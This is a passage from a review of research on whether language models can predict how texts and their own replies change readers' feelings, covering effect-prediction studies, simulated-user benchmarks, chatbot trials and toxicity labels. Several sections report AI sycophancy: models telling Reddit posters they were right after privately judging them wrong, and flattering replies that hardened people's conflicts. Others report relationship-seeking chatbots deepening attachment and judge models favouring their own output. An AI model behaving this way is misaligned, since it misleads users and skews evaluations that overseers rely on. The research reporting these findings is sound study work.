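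The forecasters in Lau and colleagues' experiments made the opposite mistake and adjusted too much for labels such as "Democrat". Neither result shows how a model would predict a particular person's reaction to a text. But people of the same age, gender and race can feel very differently about the same rejection, so even a model that used those facts perfectly might gain little from them.

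## Whether models can predict the change a text causes

A model can predict people's answers well and still misjudge how much a text changes those answers. The tests that compared models with average ratings of words and videos measured only levels of feeling, whereas the effect of a text is often a small difference between two levels.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The error in a predicted effect is the difference between two other errors:

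error in effect = error with the text − error without the text

Suppose a group of rejected applicants would have an average distress of 50 without a reply and 54 after reading one. Two models predict both averages.

| | Without the reply | With the reply | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported distress | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Model X | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| Model Y | 52 | 51 | −1 |

Model X's two predictions are both 12 points too high, so the errors cancel and it gets the effect exactly right. Model Y is never off by more than 3 points, but it predicts that a harmful reply will slightly help.

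Such mistakes are even harder to see in scores for individual predictions. Suppose a model's errors about individual applicants have a standard deviation of 30 points. If it also overestimated everyone's distress after the reply by 5 points, which is more than the whole effect, its typical error would rise only from 30 to 30.4 points (√(30² + 5²)).

### Accurate answers and inaccurate effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether models that predict answers well also predict effects well. They used an experiment in which researchers had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to none. The interventions included a message about the scientific consensus and an exercise in writing a letter to future generations.

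Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received a profile of each participant, which included age, education, possessions and politics, and the text of any intervention the participant had been given. The models predicted the participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured as the number of trees the participant earned in a tree-planting task. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the models with two simple regression methods.

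| | Average error on individual answers | Average error on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Models' error relative to regressions | 1.07 times | 2.10 times |

The regressions had a large advantage. Li and Ji fitted a separate one for each intervention, using answers from people who had received it, while the models had only the text. Nobody could fit such a regression for a new message. The measured effects were also imprecise, because each intervention reached only about 80 people per country, and this probably inflated all the errors. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that regressions are better forecasters, but it does show that two methods can be nearly equally accurate on answers and still differ twofold on effects.

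Choosing a prompt by how well it predicts people's answers can make its predictions of an intervention's effect less accurate. A researcher who hasn't yet run an experiment can only check a prompt against people who received no intervention, so Li and Ji chose prompts that way too. The prompt with the lowest error on answers, for all three models, included the answers of six similar participants. But it raised the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. One likely reason is that the six examples came from people who had received the same intervention as the participant whose answer was being predicted, or none if that participant had received none. Any chance difference between the two sets of examples could then look like an effect.

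Another prompt told the models to infer a participant's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting an answer. This prompt reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. It had mixed results in predicting individual answers, so a researcher who looked only at those results would probably have rejected the prompt.

The models' accuracy in predicting answers was also a poor guide to where they predicted effects well. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only .10. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments with 20,785 participants in total.

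When three interventions were rewritten to argue for the opposite conclusion, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but its predicted effects on action followed no clear pattern. The model seemed to infer people's actions from their attitudes. Belief and action correlated at .39 in its predictions, but at only .11 among real participants.

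Li and Ji analysed effects on belief, policy support and action, but not on emotions, even though one intervention was designed to induce negative ones. A model might make a similar mistake about feelings if it inferred them from opinions, for example by assuming that anyone who disagrees with a text will be upset by it. The study can't show whether models do this, and it used only small, older models.

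### Experiments that models predicted well

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported much better results. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer in each condition and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predicted and actual effects correlated at .85, which equalled or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been made public before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it.

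These findings are compatible with Li and Ji's. Hewitt and colleagues' correlation measures whether the effects a model predicts to be larger actually are larger, while Li and Ji measured how many points the predictions were off. The 70 experiments also covered many different questions, whereas the 11 climate interventions had similar aims, which probably made their effects harder to tell apart.

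Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested GPT-4 on a study closer to emotion. In it, 7,665 people in 23 countries saw a man or a woman respond to an incident at work with or without anger, then rated that person on six traits, including competence, warmth and being out of control. The study produced 24 effects of anger, one for each combination of trait, gender of the person shown and gender of the participant, and none had been published yet.

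Lippert and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects directly instead of simulating participants, which avoids subtracting one imperfect prediction from another. GPT-4's average prediction over 50 attempts correlated with the real effects at .89, compared with .87 for the average forecast of 119 researchers. The average squared errors were also close, at .03 for GPT-4 and .02 for the researchers. The older GPT-3.5 had a correlation of .07.

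But participants judged somebody else's anger and did not report their own feelings. Lippert and colleagues also note that the high correlations came largely from differences between the six traits. A forecaster who knows that anger makes a colleague look less warm and more out of control could predict much of this pattern without knowing which of two angry remarks would do more damage.

Models seem to predict an effect less accurately when it depends on something else, such as who is reading. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. The applicant's reaction to a list of her weaknesses may well involve an interaction, since it could depend on whom she blames for the rejection.

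### The right order but the wrong size

A model can rank texts correctly by their emotional effect and still predict the size of those effects no more accurately than if it had always predicted no effect. Suppose three texts raise distress by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The predictions correlate perfectly with the actual changes, but the squared errors are 4, 16 and 36, the same as if the model had predicted zero each time. Halving the predictions would remove the error.

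GPT-4's predictions for the 70 experiments came close to this. According to the economist Bickley, they were around twice as large as the real effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had predicted an effect. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of .81 with the real effects, but their squared error was only 10% lower than if it had predicted zero every time. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions for each experiment using results from the others, the error was 66% lower than predicting zero. These figures imply that the best single correction was to multiply every prediction by about 0.52.

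Shao and colleagues also counted how often a prediction was demonstrably within 0.20 standard deviations of the measured effect. GPT-4's predictions passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while always predicting zero would have passed on 72. GPT-4's predictions still contained some information about the effects, because they passed on 16 comparisons where predicting zero failed. Equally noisy predictions unrelated to the effects would be expected to do so on fewer than two.

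Doubling every effect is a less harmful mistake than adding 40 points to everything, as Forecaster A did. Doubling doesn't change whether an effect is positive or negative, so a model that made this mistake would still identify which drafts are worse than sending nothing. But it could leave out useful criticism because it predicted twice as much hurt as the criticism would cause.

Some of the exaggeration in other studies comes from simulated people being too alike. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A 4-point rise in distress has a d of 0.2 if people's scores have a standard deviation of 20. If a model correctly predicts this rise but its simulated people's scores have a standard deviation of only 2, d is 2.0. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*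 that simulated survey respondents tend to give nearly unanimous answers to some questions and to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

This problem persists in recent models. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, compared GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with Chiron, a model they had trained partly on the results of social science experiments. On 25 effects from studies outside Chiron's training data, the general-purpose models' average errors in d ranged from 1.25 to 3.90, while Chiron's was 0.22. Psychologists call a d of 0.8 large, so errors above 1 are very large. They probably arose more because the simulated people gave almost identical answers, which inflates d, than because the models predicted the averages badly.

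That can't explain why GPT-4 overestimated the effects in Shao and colleagues' reanalysis, which divided both the real and the predicted effects by the standard deviation of real people's answers. Perhaps real participants skim a message or think about something else, whereas a simulated participant has little else to react to. People similarly overestimate how much an event will affect them when they focus on it and forget the rest of their week.

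Newer models don't always exaggerate. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the background answers of 4,003 Americans from an experiment on climate attitudes. Some of them had read that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed how willing people were to speak up about the issue (0.007 standard deviations). Sonnet's prediction of 0.028 was close, though a prediction of zero would have been closer.

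The message had a much larger effect on what people thought others believed and did about climate change, moving these beliefs by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet predicted only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. It was better at predicting whose beliefs would change most, and correctly predicted a larger change among people who had underestimated public support. Halving the predictions, which would have made GPT-4's more accurate, would have made Sonnet's underestimate worse. Researchers therefore need real measurements to find the right correction, which may differ between models and outcomes.

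### How much data a model's knowledge is worth

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose measuring a model's knowledge by how much data it could replace. The equivalent sample size is the smallest number of people whose data would allow an ordinary statistical method to predict as accurately as the language model does without any:

N* = the smallest N for which error(method trained on N people) ≤ error(language model)

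Using a long-running survey of US households, Gao and colleagues found that a model predicted hourly wages as accurately as a statistical method fitted to data from about 20 people, and home ownership as accurately as one fitted to data from about 600. A better statistical method would need data from fewer people to match the model.

Gao and colleagues extend the measure to effects, and a simplified version shows how it works. The obvious alternative to asking a model is to run an experiment with n people in each of two groups and compare their average distress. The standard error of the result is SD × √(2/n), where SD is the standard deviation of people's distress. If a model's predicted effects are typically wrong by e points, the experiment matches it when:

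n = 2 × (SD/e)²

With a standard deviation of 20, a model that is typically wrong by 5 points is as accurate as an experiment with 32 people in each group, and one that is typically wrong by 2 points is as accurate as an experiment with 200 in each group. If texts typically change distress by only 2 points, always predicting zero is also as accurate as the larger experiment, so the equivalent sample size of a model's forecasts should be compared with that of predicting no effect.

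Applying this formula to Shao and colleagues' figures implies that GPT-4's original predictions were equivalent to an experiment only about 1.1 times as large as the one equivalent to predicting zero. After rescaling, the ratio was about 2.9. Both ratios are rough because they ignore sampling error in the measured effects.

### Changes in readers' own feelings

Su and colleagues come closer to measuring how a text changes emotions, because readers in their study rated their own feelings repeatedly during each literary excerpt. GPT-5.6-sol's ratings of pleasantness were too low on average, but its predicted changes between consecutive segments had a median correlation of .692 with the changes readers reported.

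The models often predicted emotional changes that departed from the usual course of a story. Su and colleagues identified 58 changes in pleasantness of at least half a point that went against the average pattern in the other excerpts. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly predicted the direction of 69% to 76% of these changes. They were somewhat less accurate for arousal, correctly predicting 61% to 68% of 41 such changes.

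This is encouraging evidence that recent models can tell which passage will make readers feel worse than the one before. It is weaker evidence about the emotional impact of a whole text. Readers gave their first rating only after the first segment, so we can't tell from the ratings whether an excerpt left them happier or sadder than before they started. Su and colleagues also didn't randomly assign anyone to read something else or nothing at all. They scored the models against the average of about 11 readers per excerpt, not against individual readers.

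## Models forecasting the effect of their own replies

To avoid hurting a rejected applicant's feelings, a chatbot has to predict how its own reply will make the applicant feel. No published study seems to test this ability directly. A direct test would have a model write a reply and predict how the reader will feel, then show the reader the reply and ask how they feel. Existing studies leave out at least one of these steps. In some, models predict how real people felt about replies that other models wrote. In others, a second model stands in for the reader. Trials with real users measure their feelings, but the chatbot doesn't predict them.

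### What changes when the forecaster wrote the text

A model judging its own reply has more information than most of the forecasters described so far. It has the exact wording, whereas the students in the playpen experiment had only a summary. It also has the rest of the conversation. Koga and colleagues' model scored more than twice as high at forecasting a listener's reaction when it had the earlier dialogue.

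The model can also revise a draft before anyone reads it. This should make its replies gentler, but it also makes the forecast for the reply it sends too optimistic. Suppose the model writes five drafts that would all leave the applicant's distress at 30, and its forecasts are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. If it sends the draft with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be about 18 on average, because the lowest of five such errors is typically about 12 points below zero. With 20 drafts, the lowest forecast would be about 11 on average, although the applicant's distress would still be 30.

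Choosing the draft with the lowest forecast distress still helps if the drafts differ in their true effects. If those effects also have a standard deviation of 10, choosing the lowest of five forecasts reduces her distress by about 8 points compared with a random draft, although the forecast reduction is about 16.

A model that doesn't recognise a remark as patronising may both write it and forecast that it will do no harm. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 first drafts would upset their readers, and the model recognises 15 of these and fixes them. It sends the other five, forecasting no distress for any of them. If researchers tested it on the first drafts, it would spot 75% of the upsetting texts, but on the replies that people actually read, it would spot none. Tests on other people's writing resemble the easier test on first drafts, because the model has had no chance to fix the texts it recognises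 as upsetting.

A model's answer can also depend on whether it is talking to the person concerned. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent evaluations of Reddit posters with their replies to the same posts. On a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sometimes judged that a poster was in the wrong but told the poster otherwise. All seven did this more often when the context included the poster's feelings. On a forum for unpopular opinions, including feelings mostly moved the models from disagreement to neutrality, and seldom to agreement. The study didn't test forecasts, but a forecast made during a conversation could shift in the same way.

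### Predicting reactions to another model's replies

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a direct test. Eleven adults in the United States had 200 conversations with chatbots on randomly assigned topics such as debt, break-ups and hobbies. They filled in the PANAS questionnaire before and after each conversation, and tagged the moments when their mood changed. For each turn, they also compared three replies: the chatbot's original reply, a second one it wrote after learning what they had wanted, and one they wrote themselves.

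Eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversations and predicted the participants' answers. They named only 16% to 25% of the emotions participants had tagged, and their highest F1 score was .141. Three human annotators who tried the task on seven of the conversations also scored low, between .17 and .19.

The eleven models correctly predicted which of two replies a participant preferred between 45% and 65% of the time, with Opus 4.7 the most accurate. Guessing would give 50%. For five of the models, the predicted ranking of the three replies had a slight negative correlation with the participants' ranking on average. Some of the differences between models may reflect how highly each one rates human writing in general, because one of the three replies was always written by the participant.

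No forecaster could have come close to 100% accuracy. One of the three annotators had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later correctly identified only 60% of their own preferences. The annotators' overall accuracy ranged from 50% to 72%.

In 40 of the 200 conversations, participants' negative feelings rose by at least five points without a similar rise in positive feelings. When caution is the priority, these are the most important conversations to anticipate, but the models tracked emotions worst in them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for naming a similar emotion, they scored .195, compared with .287 when the participant's mood improved. They also scored lower for participants with a mental health diagnosis (.202) than for those without one (.310), although only five participants had a diagnosis. The chatbot's replies did not necessarily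 cause the rise in negative feelings, since someone who has spent half an hour discussing their debts might feel worse whatever the chatbot wrote.

The models also predicted each participant's final PANAS ratings, but Lubrano and colleagues removed each model's typical error before scoring these forecasts. Forecaster A from the invented example, whose forecasts were all 40 points too high, would not be penalized. The score therefore measures whether a model can tell which conversations ended badly, and a model could score well while greatly exaggerating how bad people felt.

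Each model also drafted its own reply at every turn. Another model, Mistral Large, rated these drafts, and the participants never read them. The ratings correlated only weakly (.12) with how accurately the drafting model predicted participants' preferences, so a model that writes well-rated replies may still be poor at forecasting what people want. By another of the benchmark's measures, ten of the eleven models favoured their own draft over the participant's version. The drafts may have been better, but nobody asked the participants to compare the two.

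### How a simulated user works

Recruiting people to read thousands of replies is slow and expensive, and it can be unethical if the replies might hurt them. Many researchers therefore use a simulated user, a language model playing a person. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure.

A model first invents a persona, with an age, occupation, hobbies and way of speaking. It then adds a goal, a hidden intention and an event that led to the conversation. A simulated applicant's stated goal might be to find out what went wrong, while her hidden intention is to hear that the rejection wasn't her fault. The model also writes rules in advance for how she will react to different kinds of reply.

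The chatbot under test then replies to her opening message. The model playing her works through a series of questions about how the reply would affect her, writes down her private thoughts and updates a number that represents her mood:

new mood = f(persona, goals, conversation so far, previous mood)

Here f is the language model itself. It then writes her answer, taking her new mood into account, and the cycle repeats until the conversation ends. Her final mood is the chatbot's score.

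That score is another empathic forecast. If the rules specify that the applicant wants reassurance, a chatbot that reassures her will score well, whether or not real applicants would feel better. A simulated user also can't show a kind of distress that its underlying model hasn't learned, so a chatbot and a simulated user built on similar models could easily miss the same harm.

One advantage of simulation over experiments with people is that researchers can return a simulated applicant to the same starting point and give her a different reply, or none. They can then calculate the difference between the two outcomes for one individual. The simulations described here use only part of this advantage, because they compare chatbots with each other and not with giving no reply.

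Simulated people may also be too cheerful. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations written by models were significantly more positive than real human chats. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner were less positive than the others, and o3 came closest to the human pattern. If simulated users recover too easily, a benchmark that relies on them will understate how much hurtful replies upset people.

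### What researchers checked the scores against

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of .82 between the simulated user's mood and scores on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess relationships such as the one between a counsellor and a client. DeepSeek-V3, which also played the simulated users by default, filled in the questionnaire based on their private thoughts. The correlation shows that the model's mood scores were consistent with the thoughts it wrote alongside them, but it isn't evidence that a real person would have felt the same.

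*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better check, using a simulated user with three parts. The first updates the user's thoughts, emotions and goals after each reply, the second writes the user's next message, and the third rates the finished conversation from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including how much it improved the user's mood. GPT-4o runs the first two parts and Qwen3-235B runs the third.

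For the check, 50 people each discussed a real personal problem with up to five chatbots and rated the conversations, 183 of which were usable. The table shows how well Qwen3-235B's ratings of the same conversations correlated with the participants' ratings.

| What the model had | Mood improvement | Problem resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | .43 | .35 |
| Conversation and user's profile | .54 | .49 |
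| Conversation, profile and simulated thoughts | .61 | .57 |

By the formula used for the HIV clinic, a model with a correlation of .43 would correctly rank two random conversations by mood improvement 64% of the time, and one with a correlation of .61 would do so 71% of the time. Imagining the user's thoughts apparently helps a model judge how a conversation went. The profile also helped, perhaps because it described the person's personality, problem and goals, whereas the age, gender and race that other researchers gave to models did not help.

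However, real people wrote the user's messages in all 183 conversations, and only the private thoughts were artificial. The check therefore supports using a model to score a real conversation, but it is weaker evidence about the benchmark itself, in which a model also writes the user's messages. After the conversation, participants also judged how much their mood had improved, but they might have felt better by then even without the chatbot.

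In the full benchmark, Qwen3-235B scored 20 chatbots, including itself, and gave itself the highest average, 4.13 out of 5, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 4.12. Ye and colleagues suggest that Qwen did well partly because it was trained mainly on Chinese, the benchmark's main language, but a preference for its own writing would produce the same result. The human ratings can't be used to test these explanations because Qwen3-235B was not one of the five chatbots participants used.

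*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) follows a simulated user for more than 40 turns. GPT-4o plays someone in a distressing situation, such as regretting their choices in life, who receives bad news during the conversation. The user might go to a family gathering and compare badly with more successful peers. A separate model rates how positive the user's mood is at each turn. One of the main metrics is the average of these ratings, and chatbots score higher on another if they lift users out of low moods and prevent relapses.

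To check the ratings, three experts labelled the turns of nearly 2,000 existing dialogues as positive or negative. The rating model agreed with them about 75% of the time in Chinese and 90% in English. This check tests only whether the model can recognise emotion in text. The experts were also labelling other people's conversations, and Labat and colleagues found that outside annotators often miss what participants report feeling. Even perfect agreement would not show that people react to bad news and kind replies as GPT-4o does.

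*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to severe harm, including addiction, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender, income and circumstances. It then wrote all the user's messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse. Four models replied, and GPT-5-mini labelled each reply by whether it made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. It labelled 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely.

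The simulated users in this study never react to the chatbot's replies. In one scenario, a young girl called Mia grows dependent on a chatbot. Even if the chatbot persuaded her to confide in her teacher, her next message would be the one GPT-5 had already written. The study therefore doesn't simulate how a reply affects the user's mood, and its labels are judgements about whether the reply was appropriate.

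A co-author with a background in psychology reviewed a random sample of the scenarios for plausibility, but plausible scenarios can still receive wrong labels. On average, 87% of GPT-5's replies were labelled as helpful, compared with 57% for the next best model. GPT-5 may be safer, or the result may be biased because GPT-5 also wrote the users' messages and a smaller model from the same family labelled the replies. The real cases also don't show how often similar replies lead to harm, because the researchers chose them for their bad outcomes.

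| Simulation | Who plays the user | Who scores | What the researchers checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | The same model | A questionnaire that DeepSeek-V3 filled in |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | 50 people's ratings of their own conversations |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o | A separate rating model | Experts' labels of other people's dialogues |
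| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | GPT-5, in advance | GPT-5-mini | A co-author's review of some scenarios |

None of the four checks compares a simulated person's change in mood with the change in a real person who received the same reply.

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a language model rated how empathetic a chatbot's messages were as it coached people to exercise. Users found the chatbot more useful when its messages were rated more empathetic, but the correlation was only .25. The correlations with users' confidence and their intention to follow the advice were about .15. These outcomes aren't ratings of mood, but the weak correlations suggest that an empathetic tone is a poor guide to what people take from a conversation.

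### Trials with real users

Randomised trials measure how real people feel after using chatbots, but they seldom record a forecast. An exception is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by De Freitas and colleagues (2025), though the forecasts came from users rather than the chatbot. Talking to a chatbot designed to act as a companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much the companion would help, which is the reverse of the impact bias.

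In another of their studies, the companion reduced loneliness repeatedly over a week. Trials that ran for longer found less benefit. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with a text or voice chatbot for four weeks. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. Those who used it most each day were also lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without one.

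Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with more than 3,500 people, adjusting a chatbot's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions were appealing at first but became less so over four weeks, while users became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of heavy use produced no detectable benefit to users' psychological and social health. A forecast based on how much users enjoyed the first conversation would have been too optimistic about the month as a whole.

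People can also like flattering replies that may make their situation worse. In experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had some participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't show how the participants felt weeks later or whether their conflicts got worse.

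The main results of the trials by Fang, Kirk and Cheng show why a forecast has to specify a time, although they don't compare forecasts with what people later felt. Suppose a chatbot tells the applicant that her interviewers were unfair, and her distress that evening is 15 points lower than it would have been without the reply. If the reply leads her to send the same weak cover letter to five more companies, she may be much unhappier a month later than if she had read a list of its faults. A forecast could correctly predict her distress that evening without predicting this later effect.

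People's view of a chatbot can also change within one conversation. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated a chatbot's empathy turn by turn, and their judgements were easily disrupted when the chatbot lost track of the conversation or didn't meet their expectations. A model that correctly forecasts the effect of most of its replies could still misjudge a conversation if it fails to predict that one reply will disappoint the user.

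### Support that readers like and experts question

Developers often ask people which replies they prefer, partly because preferences are easier to collect than information about how people feel later. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested what such ratings miss. They distinguish soothing someone from offering another way to see the situation and from endorsing the person's account of who or what is to blame. Telling the applicant "That must have been a horrible email to open" would soothe her, while "They strung you along" would endorse her view that the company had treated her badly.

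GPT-5.6 Luna replied to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made its replies more soothing. As a friend, it endorsed more and offered fewer alternative views, while as a therapist it did the opposite. It also endorsed more when people were venting than when they were asking for advice.

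Two annotators with clinical training coded 60 of the replies, and 94 members of the public rated a larger set that included those 60, with about three people rating each reply. Both annotators marked the same 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the public raters identified 18 of them (60%). Because there were so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. When both annotators agreed that a form of endorsement was absent, the majority of public raters agreed 86% of the time, so the public raters' main error was missing endorsement that was present.

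The experts also found endorsement hard to judge, with agreement between them of .40, where 1 is perfect, compared with .80 for soothing. The 60% therefore applies only to cases clear enough for both experts to mark. Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, matched the experts' average judgement of endorsement better (.63 and .65) than the public's average did (.41). A model may therefore be able to flag endorsement that readers overlook, but neither of these models was judging its own replies.

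The public rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings can fail to reflect differences in what replies do. But the friend's replies were only about 0.3 standard deviations higher on endorsement than the therapist's, so raters might have found the two about equally helpful even if they had noticed every instance of endorsement.

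The raters were also reading replies to strangers' problems. Someone angry about her own rejection might find it even harder to notice that a chatbot is just agreeing with her, or she might find the agreement hollow. Endorsement is also sometimes deserved, because some companies do treat applicants badly. The study didn't measure how anyone felt after reading a reply, so we can't tell which of the 12 missed endorsements, if any, would have left the person worse off.

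## What distress labels in harm benchmarks measure

A harm benchmark attaches a label to each reply, and the label's meaning depends on the question the rater answered. Suppose a rejected job applicant tells a chatbot that she feels worthless, and it replies that her cover letter looked rushed. A moderator checks the reply against a list of banned content and finds no violation. An annotator reports that it didn't upset him. His colleague predicts that it would upset most applicants. A psychologist judges it unsuitable for someone who has just said she feels worthless. A benchmark could record any of these answers as the reply's harm score.

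Only the colleague made an empathic forecast. The moderator applied a rule. The annotator reported a real feeling, but it was his own, about somebody else's cover letter, and he may be hardened to unkind replies if he reads hundreds a week. The psychologist compared the reply with a professional standard, which may rest partly on a forecast of the applicant's feelings but doesn't have to, since the quality of clinical advice doesn't determine whether it hurts or relieves the person who receives it.

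Disagreement between annotators also means different things depending on the question. If ten annotators report their own feelings and give ten different answers, they could all be right, because people react differently. If they give ten different predictions of how the average applicant would feel, at least nine of them are wrong, because there is only one right answer.

### What "toxic" means

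The best-known label of this kind comes from Perspective API, a free tool that has scored the toxicity of text from 0 to 1 since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that owns the tool, will close it on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the scores will remain in published results and datasets.

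Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This is a forecast of what other people will do rather than how they will feel. The applicant might be badly hurt by a reply and keep typing, or she might leave because she is bored.

Other descriptions of the label differ on whose behaviour the rater has to predict. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced the tool, also refers to "someone" leaving. The project page of Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the models, refers to comments that people said were likely to make "them" leave. Detoxify, an open-source alternative trained on Jigsaw's data, uses "you" in its definition. A rater who follows either of the last two wordings is predicting their own behaviour. Because people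 tend to expect media to affect others more than themselves, raters given "someone" could label more of the same comments toxic than raters given "you".

Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition of "toxic" requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas the instructions to annotators accepted either one. Raters may therefore have labeled some comments "toxic" only because they sounded rude, without predicting whether they would drive anyone away.

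Perspective's model learned from these labels and gives high scores to comments that resemble the ones raters called toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say the score doesn't measure severity or the share of raters who agreed. A comment that scores 0.9 therefore isn't necessarily more upsetting than one that scores 0.6.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension spent six weeks hiding posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that Detoxify scored above 0.3. That group spent 9% less time on Facebook, whereas hiding toxic text should have increased their time there if such text drove people away.

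Hartmann and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence against Perspective's definition. The evidence is only indirect, because people can leave a discussion without leaving Facebook. But the experiment is a good reason not to infer feelings from behaviour, since someone may keep reading because a post made them angry.

A second experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues came closer to measuring how much readers mind toxic text. The researchers showed posts to 4,120 people and asked how much they would need to be paid to read similar ones. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. But they wanted no more for a profane post than for a milder version, and they found the profane post more entertaining, although a single toxicity label covers both hateful and profane posts.

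### From a distressed message to a score

Newer benchmarks rely on clinical standards. For Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations in which an imaginary user is in distress, with a focus on suicide and self-harm. A language model drafted a list of criteria for a good reply to most of the conversations. The clinicians then rewrote the criteria, added more and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. The chatbot under test writes its reply without seeing the list. Three other language models decide whether the reply meets each criterion, and the majority wins. The score for the conversation is:

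score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In a made-up example from the paper, the user feels that everything is heavy and will never improve. One criterion, weighted 12, is to acknowledge the user's pain without agreeing that things are hopeless. Another, weighted 18, is to give the number of a US crisis line. If these were the only criteria, a kind reply without the number would score 40%, and a cold reply with the number would score 60%. That may be the right order, since the number could save the user's life, but the score doesn't predict which reply would make the user feel better.

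The criteria most related to the user's feelings concern de-escalation, which means offering practical steps to reduce distress. The judges check whether the reply contains such steps, not whether they work. The median model met 46% of these criteria by weight and 71% of all criteria, while the best model met 88% overall.

Rein and colleagues checked the judges against three clinicians on 75 of the conversations. Agreement between the judges and each clinician averaged .73 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with .64 among the clinicians. This is good evidence that the judges apply the criteria much as clinicians would.

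There is much less evidence that a higher-scoring reply is better. The clinicians also said whether they would send each final reply. The replies they would send met 67% of the criteria, compared with 58% for those they wouldn't, but the clinicians barely agreed about which to send (.05). Rein and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the share of criteria met rather than the quality of care, and they don't claim that it predicts harm to real people.

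### Ratings of danger

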